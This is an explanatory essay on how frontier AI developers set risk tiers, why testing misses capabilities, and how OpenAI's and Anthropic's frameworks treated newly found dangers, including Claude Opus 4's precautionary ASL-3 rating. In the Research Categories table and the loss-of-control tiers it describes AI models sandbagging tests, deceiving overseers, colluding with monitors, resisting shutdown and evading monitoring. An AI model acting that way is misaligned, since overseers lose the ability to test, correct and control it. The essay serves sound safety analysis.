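# Rating the risk of AI capabilities that testing did not anticipate

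## How risk tiers work and how an assessment misses a capability

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that build them test them for dangerous abilities before release. Since September 2023, these companies have also been publishing safety frameworks, which are policies that name the dangers a company tests for and commit it to particular steps when a model reaches a given level. Most frameworks have a few fixed levels, with a set of precautions for each. This works if someone measures the right ability accurately before release. Sometimes an ability, or the harm it can do, becomes apparent only after release. Someone then has to notice it, choose a level for it, and decide what to do if no level fits.

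### From a feared harm to a safeguard

A framework starts from a feared harm, such as a deliberate epidemic. The developer writes a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI model could help cause that harm. For example, the model might give someone with a little scientific training expert guidance that nobody else would give them. The developer then sets a capability threshold, which describes the ability that would make this path realistic. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The most common threat models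 involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

No developer can test such an ability directly, because that would mean carrying out the attack. Developers instead use proxy tests, such as exam questions on laboratory work, practice break-ins on a sealed network, and trials that compare novices with and without the model. The developer chooses an alarm level on the proxy. A model that reaches it enters a higher risk tier, one of a few fixed levels of danger, and the developer must then put certain safeguards in place. OpenAI has two such tiers, High, which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which requires them while the model is still in development. Microsoft grades models in four steps from low to critical. Magic, a company that builds coding models, uses a single benchmark score. METR reports that once a model scores more than 50% on the coding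 benchmark LiveCodeBench, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further.

Companies set risk tiers in advance because safeguards take time to build, and because a company that waits for the score will be writing the rule in launch week, when it has money at stake. OpenAI wrote in its first framework, which METR quoted in an earlier edition of the comparison, that grading risk would let it "get in front of escalating threats". But a list of tiers made early is a guess, often a rough one, about which dangers will matter and how they will show up in a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many frameworks draw no explicit link between a capability and its effect in the world, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists tiers that differ between developers although the dangers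 are much the same. Some companies leave room to revise their tiers. OpenAI studies certain dangers for which it has no thresholds yet, and Anthropic promised, in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no settled threshold.

Risk tiers mostly grade capability, meaning what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it. Testers use prompting, tools and further training to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. OpenAI and Anthropic both committed to testing versions of their models that rarely refuse harmful requests, because a refusal hides an ability without removing it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to define their tiers by capability, and allows them to add propensity,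 which is what a model tends to do unasked.

### Four ways to miss

An assessment can miss a capability in four ways, all of which can be illustrated with a household that has a toddler. The parents start by trying to keep him away from the medicine.

- *Underestimated level*: the danger was on the list, but the test put the ability too low. The parents check how high the child can reach, one evening when he is tired, and choose a shelf that he can reach perfectly well on tiptoe.
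- *Later gain*: the test was right on the day, and then new tools, further training or better scaffolding (software around a model that gives it memory and lets it work through a task in many steps) raised the ability. The child learns to push a chair to the shelf.
- *Unlisted danger*: nobody tested for the harm, because it was on no list. The medicine is safe, and the child has worked out the latch on the front door.
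- *Unforeseen propensity*: the developer knew that the model could do the thing and did not know that it would. The parents have watched the child turn on the bath taps. They did not expect him to do it alone at five in the morning.

Each kind of miss has a different remedy. Developers can guard against underestimating a capability's level by testing harder, and against later gains by leaving a safety margin or testing again. To find a danger that isn't on the list, someone has to search without knowing what they are looking for. Testers can detect a propensity by watching the model do ordinary work. A capability test reveals little about how often a behaviour would occur unprompted, because it pushes the model towards that behaviour.

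### One model, two scores

Suppose a developer fears that its model could let untrained people break into company networks. (The figures are invented.) The proxy test consists of 100 practice break-ins, and the developer's experts believe that a model that completes 50 of them could do real damage, so the alarm level is 50%. There are two tiers, standard and heightened. Before release, the model completes 20 break-ins using a plain command line, so it gets the standard tier.

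Eight months later, someone outside the company writes software that lets the same model keep notes, make several attempts and check its own work. With this software, the model completes 55 without any retraining. On this evidence it belongs in the heightened tier, but the public has been using it under standard safeguards.

A safety margin is the gap that a developer leaves between a test's alarm level and the true threshold, to allow for error. Here is what two sizes of margin would have done, if a score equal to the alarm level counts as reaching it:

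| | Score | No margin (alarm at 50%) | Margin of 15 points (alarm at 35%) | Margin of 30 points (alarm at 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, plain tools | 20% | standard | standard | heightened |
| Eight months later, better tools | 55% | heightened | heightened | heightened |

The 15-point margin does not change the outcome in the example. Call the true threshold *T*, the margin *m*, the first score *s* and the later gain *g*, all in percentage points. The alarm goes off at *T* − *m*. The assessment misses a model when *s* is below *T* − *m* but *s* + *g* is at or above *T*, which cannot happen if *m* is at least as large as *g*. The gain in the example was 35 points. A margin of 30 happened to be enough for this model, but a model that first scored 16% would not have set off the alarm and would have ended at 51%.

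The developer therefore needs to know *g* beforehand, which is hard. A wide margin is also burdensome, because with the alarm at 20%, every model that scores between 20% and 50% gets heightened safeguards, even if its score never rises. The developer can instead test again. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for another assessment once six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. It used calendar time as a proxy for *g* because, as METR quotes the company, it had no metric for the improvements' effect. Developers can also resolve a doubtful score by precautionary classification, which means placing the model in the higher tier because the evidence cannot rule that tier out.

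The same two scores can fall under different headings. If the note-keeping software existed before release and the developer did not use it, this is an underestimated level, and better testing would have caught it. If somebody invented the software after release, it is a later gain, and even the most careful testing at the time could not have produced the 55%. If network intrusion had not been on any list, there would have been no score to apply a margin to.

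### Why abilities arrive unannounced

Developers can forecast a bigger model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, very accurately because loss falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this smooth trend with the erratic improvement of particular skills. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. The paper compares this to weather forecasting, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

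They also observed that a language model accepts any input, so its makers may not learn of an ability until somebody happens to type an input that brings it out. This bears more on unlisted dangers than any curve does. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get it to talk about anything. The designers had in effect given them general access to the model.

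*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples. One is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general architecture and far more training. Techniques can be emergent too. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only once models reached roughly 100 billion parameters. A tester who had tried that technique on a small model would have had good reason to drop it, and would then have underestimated the large one.

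Schaeffer and colleagues raised the main objection in 2023. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that emergence may be a mirage produced by the choice of metric, because scores that give credit only for a fully correct answer jump sharply while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. For example, if a task requires twenty correct steps and errors at each step are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%.

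Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They reported that on six of their tasks, a smoother measure was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice tasks, where partial credit is not the issue, and that they could not use the smoother measure to predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

Schaeffer's argument offers only limited reassurance about risk tiers, because an attacker also needs all twenty steps to work. If the harm depends on complete success, it can jump even when the skill does not. The argument does imply that a developer could look for warning in the per-step measure, provided someone is tracking it.

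Later work suggests that task performance can be forecast only some of the time. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and score in 18 of them (39%). Of the other 28, only some improved suddenly, while the rest got worse with scale, fluctuated or showed no trend. Some tasks also behaved regularly in one team's set-up and irregularly in another's. The paper relies on other teams' experiments, one set of which stopped at a billion parameters, and it allows that better methods may fix the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which proposes one such method, still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge, but it cites Lourie and colleagues for this and so adds little independent evidence.

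The strongest opposing claim comes from Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe tracked internal precursors of an ability during training and forecast when the ability would appear in individual training runs. To count false alarms, Howe built 33 comparison runs in which the ability could not develop. The paper has one author, the models are small, and the method covers only named abilities whose precursors researchers already understand. If it holds up on large models, it would help with abilities that are on the list, but not with abilities nobody has named, because developers would not know which precursors to track.

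### Why test scores run low

The surprises above come from training a bigger model. Others come from improvements made after training, which are much cheaper to produce. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted these improvements into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for further training. They compared them by compute-equivalent gain, which is *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the amount of computing used to train the model and *C′* is the estimated amount that training would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement.

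Most of the surveyed techniques scored above 5, and some above 20. Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computing to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computing as its original training. Across the survey, that figure was typically under 1%, though some techniques greatly increased the computing needed to run the model, in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more.

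These numbers are uncertain because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. They say that they lack high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains are also narrow. For example, giving a model a calculator improves its arithmetic. The cost figures still matter for tiers because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many can afford to improve one, and the developer may be the last to find out. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", the safety margin in the worked example, with protective measures starting below the level that looks dangerous today. In its framework, OpenAI similarly treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

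How low do ordinary tests run? The best recent measurement comes from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. They gave up to 12 frontier models far more room to work than published tests usually allow, counting it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, and in some of the runs told them whether each answer was right. The results varied a great deal by subject:

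| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
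| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The results behind the averages in the first two rows vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether they were right and 8.3 when they did not. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so the higher figure is the relevant one for some threat models. The study used one simple scaffold throughout and describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computing can bring out.

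*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which further training drew out latent abilities, so that models with similar training budgets ended up performing very differently. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) objects that published scores combine the model's own ability with the effect of its scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities applies only to one test configuration if it leaves out the method of elicitation.

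McFadyen and colleagues' most important finding for risk tiers is that newer models generally made better use of large budgets than older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models' scores mostly kept rising. A test budget that was large enough for last year's model can therefore understate what this year's model can do, and a developer who keeps the test unchanged for the sake of comparison will see less progress than there has been. On a set of 71 practice hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. A score taken while performance is still improving is a lower bound on capability, and the developer cannot tell from it how much margin to leave above it.

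## How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework decides which newly found dangers get a level

Safety margins and repeated tests help only with dangers that a developer already tests for. When someone finds a different danger, the developer must first decide whether to put it on the list. OpenAI has written two quite different sets of rules for this. With OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company set up a standing search for dangers that nobody had listed. In the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it dropped the search and introduced five tests that a danger has to pass. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework again by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

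### The 2023 beta and its search for unknown dangers

The beta covered four dangers: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or do AI research without human help. OpenAI graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical, and admitted that its thresholds were "speculative". Its scorecard graded each danger twice, once for the model without safeguards and once for the model with them. OpenAI promised to release a model only if every grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and to keep developing it only if every such grade was high or lower.

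OpenAI wrote that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It asked its Preparedness team, which ran the tests, to look for "unknown unknowns", or kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The team would follow outside research and watch for misuse of released models. If it found a new danger, it would argue for a new category in its monthly report to OpenAI's leaders, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee would assess the case, the leaders would decide, and the board could overrule them. The team could also ask to fast-track the process if a severe risk was developing quickly.

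Neither of the beta's two worked examples involves an unknown danger. In one, the team discovers a much better prompting technique and forecasts that OpenAI's next model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks for the fast track, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has enough safeguards. Cybersecurity was already a category with four levels, so the team only had to change a forecast.

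The beta's sample scorecard has a row for unknown unknowns, graded low both with and without safeguards. OpenAI made up tests to illustrate the grades in the other four rows but gave none for this one, and it is hard to imagine what such a test would look like.

### Five tests for a place on the list

Version 2 came out in April 2025. Under its rules, a danger gets thresholds and required safeguards only if it is a Tracked Category, and it becomes one by passing all of these tests:

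- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from frontier AI to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: a believable threat model ends in severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at the same scale, at the same cost and with the same kind of attacker. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline.
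- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because no workable remedy exists.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research) qualified for levels. Nuclear and radiological weapons had levels in the beta but lost them in version 2. OpenAI explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Although few people would doubt the severity of a nuclear weapon, the danger lost its levels at least partly because OpenAI could not measure it.

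The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the list of Tracked Categories, and OpenAI's leadership decides on them. The leaders have some latitude, because OpenAI wrote that it treats a capability as a Tracked Category if it meets the five criteria, but also that it "may decide" to track one that presents a real risk of severe harm.

### High and Critical

OpenAI kept the top two of the beta's four levels and redefined them. High now means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and it requires safeguards before release. Critical now means that a model opens up a new kind of route to severe harm with "no ready precedent", and it requires safeguards during development.

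| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
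| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt development of any such model until it had. It first rated a model Critical in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*.

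OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels because they played no operational part in its work. This is partly fair, since the beta's limit on release was the line between medium and high, and version 2 keeps a threshold at High. But the lower levels let outsiders see when a model was getting closer to that threshold. For example, Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had reached medium for persuasion. Readers of a version 2 assessment have to judge from the test results how close a model is to High.

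The beta framework's release limit applied to a model's risk grade with safeguards in place, so OpenAI could already release a model that was high-risk without them once it had brought the grade down. The new levels therefore changed the release rule less than Fortune (2025) suggested. Fortune described the rule as looser because OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions.

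Some abilities changed level between the beta and version 2. In the beta, a model that enabled anyone to make a known biological weapon was critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing the model further. In version 2, the same ability is High unless the model also meets one of the two descriptions of Critical, and at High OpenAI may continue developing the model with security controls. The level of an ability discovered late therefore depends on which version is in force at the time.

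### Research Categories

OpenAI also created Research Categories in 2025, for capabilities that fail at least one of the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. It promised to develop threat models for them, improve the ways of measuring them and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence justifies a change in practice. OpenAI listed five such categories, each with a "potential response":

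| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, enough for a High-level harm such as a cyberattack, without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests from how it performs in real use, which makes the tests invalid | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper limit on ability |
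| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm | Turn it into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with models that monitor it, or sabotage safeguards | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, show that the safeguards hold up against this behaviour |
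| Nuclear and Radiological | Meaningfully help someone create a radiological threat, or help them towards a nuclear one without detection | Increase safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards cover propensity as well as capability, so version 2 partly covers behaviour that a model shows without being asked. But three of the promised responses depend on another finding or decision. For example, the response to discovering that a model undermines its safeguards does not apply if the model is below High in all three Tracked Categories.

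Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new categories but found it unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure them. He also noted that OpenAI's promise to publish its capability evaluations mentions only Tracked Categories. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell if a danger in a Research Category has grown.

### A danger that nobody can measure

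Suppose that five months after OpenAI releases a model, an academic finds that it can plan market crashes. It works out a series of ordinary-looking trades that make automated funds sell, which lowers prices and makes more funds sell. Somebody with a modest brokerage account could set this off from home. (The danger is invented.)

This danger passes four of the tests fairly easily. It is plausible because the academic can describe each step from the first trade to the crash. It is severe if the crash does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, although people could argue about how much of a fall in share prices counts as damage. It is net new because one person with a small account could not have done it in 2021, though a large team at a hedge fund might have. It is instantaneous because the losses arrive within minutes. Exchanges can cancel some trades afterwards, but a danger only has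 to be instantaneous or irremediable, not both.

This danger fails the measurability test because nobody can try the trades on a real exchange. Researchers can build a simulated market, but it contains only the funds they program, and they disagree about whether real funds would react the same way. A model might crash the simulation nine times out of ten and have no effect on a real market, or fail in the simulation and crash a real one, so no available score closely tracks the potential for harm.

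The danger therefore does not become a Tracked Category, so it has no thresholds and the framework requires no safeguards against it. The model cannot be rated High or Critical for its ability to cause market crashes, however capable it is. OpenAI later placed some models in a higher tier because it could not rule that tier out, but a company can do this only where it has already defined a tier.

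The framework then requires OpenAI to look at the problem, but OpenAI can comply while keeping the model on sale unchanged. It promised to review its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns "significant new information", and the academic's finding surely qualifies. It must also review the whole framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it. It can ask the Safety Advisory Group to use the fast track, but does not have to. If it makes market crashes a Research Category, it must study them.

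The framework applies to new or updated deployments, so it doesn't cover a model that has been on sale for five months unless OpenAI changes it. OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its summary of the changes, to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, but in this case there are none to reassess. OpenAI could still restrict the model under its usage policies, and its staff might well want to, but the framework leaves that decision to them.

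Now suppose someone builds a simulator two years later that reproduces past crashes accurately. The danger then passes all five tests, and OpenAI can write a threat model, set thresholds and rate the model. The delay depended entirely on how long it took to find a good measurement, so it would have been just as long if the crashes had been ten times as bad.

It is reasonable to require a way of measuring a danger before writing an exact threshold for it. Without a test, a company cannot tell which of its models have the dangerous ability, so it would have to restrict all of them or guess which ones to restrict. It also could not tell when its precautions were sufficient. And anyone can describe a frightening danger that nobody can measure, so a company that gave each one a level would soon have a very long list. But these reasons do not explain why OpenAI has no temporary precaution for a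 released model, such as limiting who can use the ability while researchers work on a test.

### How persuasion lost its levels

OpenAI once set risk levels for persuasion but later dropped them. In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI rated a model medium if it was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. It rated a model critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which OpenAI said would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". According to Axios, recent models were at medium by April 2025, before OpenAI removed the category.

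OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable seems a more likely reason than measurability, because propaganda usually takes time to work and other people can answer it. The framework's beta version had already suggested several ways to measure persuasion, such as whether a model changed people's political beliefs or got employees to enter their passwords on a fake site.

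The 2025 essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* makes a similar guess, describing OpenAI's concerns about persuasion as mundane and reversible, but objects that the threat will not stay that way as models improve. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was right to remove the persuasion category. He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less so about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. Version 2 keeps part of what the beta had filed under persuasion. It puts deception under Undermining Safeguards and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under Long-range Autonomy.

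According to Fortune, OpenAI said it would deal with the rest through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for violations after release. Monitoring can catch uses that a laboratory test would never include. But OpenAI has to recognise the misuse when it happens, and it has no threshold for deciding when to act if a model proves much more persuasive than expected.

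### The argument over "unknown unknowns"

In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still listed "unknown unknowns" among the risks that its framework identified and evaluated. Version 2 of the framework, released two months later, no longer included a process for identifying and evaluating them. OpenAI did not list this removal among the twelve changes in version 2's change log.

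Stein-Perlman approved of the removal in a footnote: "good, that never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The first claim is persuasive about the scorecard, because a grade of low for dangers that nobody has identified means only that nobody has identified them. The claim that OpenAI ignored it is harder to check, because the monthly reports were internal and the footnote gives no evidence. Stein-Perlman also says that OpenAI ignored two other promises in the beta, to have independent auditors check its scorecard and to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for misuse. If he is right about those, it is easier to believe that OpenAI mostly didn't carry out the search.

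The opposing argument is that OpenAI gave up the only part of the framework that did not depend on knowing the danger first. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes version 2 for applying only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. It argues that OpenAI now handles unknown dangers by revising the framework once they become known, whereas the old category was meant to treat them as a threat before anyone could identify them.

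The two sides disagree about whether a company can usefully prepare for a danger it cannot name. It can take some precautions, such as releasing a model gradually, monitoring how people use it, and asking testers to look for problems without specifying what kind. But the beta did not tie any of these to the unknown-unknowns row, and a row always rated low could never trigger a safeguard. The beta did require OpenAI to search for unknown dangers, with a named team, a monthly report and a route to the board. Stein-Perlman's objection to the grade does not count against that requirement, and OpenAI could have kept the search without the grade.

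Version 2 has a looser substitute, which OpenAI describes as a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and on advice from academics, industry bodies and governments. It does not assign anyone to look for unlisted dangers, and the only review it schedules is yearly. Unlike the beta, it gives OpenAI a place for dangers it only partly understands, the Research Categories, though these help only once somebody has noticed the danger.

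### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, so the company now has two lists of dangers and two sets of levels.

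The new document sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. A hypothetical market crash that cost $5 billion would fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold but above this one. However, OpenAI limits the definition to "foreseeable and material" risks and currently addresses only four of them, so market crashes would still have no tier. The four are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

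Cyber offence, weapons and loss of control each have three tiers. For cyber offence and weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the descriptions of High and Critical. Tier 1 covers everything below Tier 2. In weapons, for example, it includes both models that are hardly more useful than a search engine and models that give experts a little help. The beta had rated the former low and the latter medium. The upper weapons tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, so nuclear weapons are again listed without a level of their own.

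The tiers for loss of control are newer. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. A Tier 1 model completes complex tasks but falls short of an expert, and deceives people only in narrow situations with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI can test for some of the Tier 2 abilities by telling a model to hide something from its monitors, though this measures whether the model can hide things, not how likely it is to do so.

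Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The danger is therefore probably back on a list more because of the law than because OpenAI changed its mind about persuasion.

OpenAI also repeats a statement from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework that a single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was true but wrote that the purpose of testing is to find an upper limit, which a developer can only get by adding a safety buffer. Version 2 did not mention a buffer. OpenAI now promises "appropriate safety margins" but does not say how large they are, so outsiders cannot check whether a margin would cover gains as large as those McFadyen and colleagues measured.

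The 2026 document sets firmer duties after release. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must reassess the risk and update its published report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include a serious incident and further training that changes what a model can do. OpenAI must also consider every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report, although it can skip the update if their abilities have not materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A real market crash would probably trigger a reassessment, but if OpenAI had only the academic's paper, it would have to decide for itself whether the paper gave it reasonable grounds.

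## Rating Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent when a level could not be ruled out

The imaginary market crash had no level because nobody could measure it, but help with biological weapons already had levels in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both had tests for it, but the tests did not settle whether their newest models had crossed the threshold. Both companies used precautionary classification, putting the model in the higher tier. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent that July and, for hacking ability, with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

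### Anthropic's safety levels in May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Fortune (2025) described as loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no significant catastrophic risk, such as a language model from 2018. Every model Anthropic released before Opus 4 was at ASL-2 or below. At ASL-2, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protected their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

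An ASL is a set of safeguards. Anthropic's CBRN-3 capability threshold, which triggered ASL-3, covered helping people with basic technical backgrounds with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-4 threat model covered substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy required the higher level unless it had shown that a model was "sufficiently far below" the relevant threshold. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", according to Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*.

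Anthropic had settled on the stronger safeguards earlier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need them but had improved on some weapons-related tests. The company therefore decided to protect its next top model at ASL-3 even if it had not established that this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to need practice running them.

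The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of weapons information. They were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that stealing files as large as the model's weights would take a long time. It said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

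### What the biological tests found

Anthropic distinguished between two kinds of test in the Claude Opus 4 system card, a public report on the model's tests and safeguards. A rule-out test is one that any model with the dangerous ability should pass, so a model that fails is probably below the threshold, but passing doesn't show that it is above. A rule-in test requires consistent success at something much closer to the real task, and usually involves a trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because these are far easier to run.

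The most realistic test was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other participants could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for participants with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for participants with Opus 4.

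Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of the control score, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that anything up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to that threshold to clear the model. This was sensible because, with the control group at 25%, an average of 70% would have reached 2.8. That is only 7 points above Opus 4's actual score, and Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points around it, so a slightly different group of participants could have changed the result.

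The upper cut-off is harder to understand. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that it comes to five times 25%, or 125%, which makes sense only if scores can go above 100%. Anthropic did not publish the grading rubric, so outsiders cannot tell whether they can.

The other tests with fixed cut-offs pointed in different directions:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
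|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, covering design and laboratory protocols | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts at each |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as was Sonnet 3.7 |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 | Better on 17 |
| Designing DNA that assembles correctly and evades the screening used by DNA suppliers | Both, for at least one pathogen | Never both |
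| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

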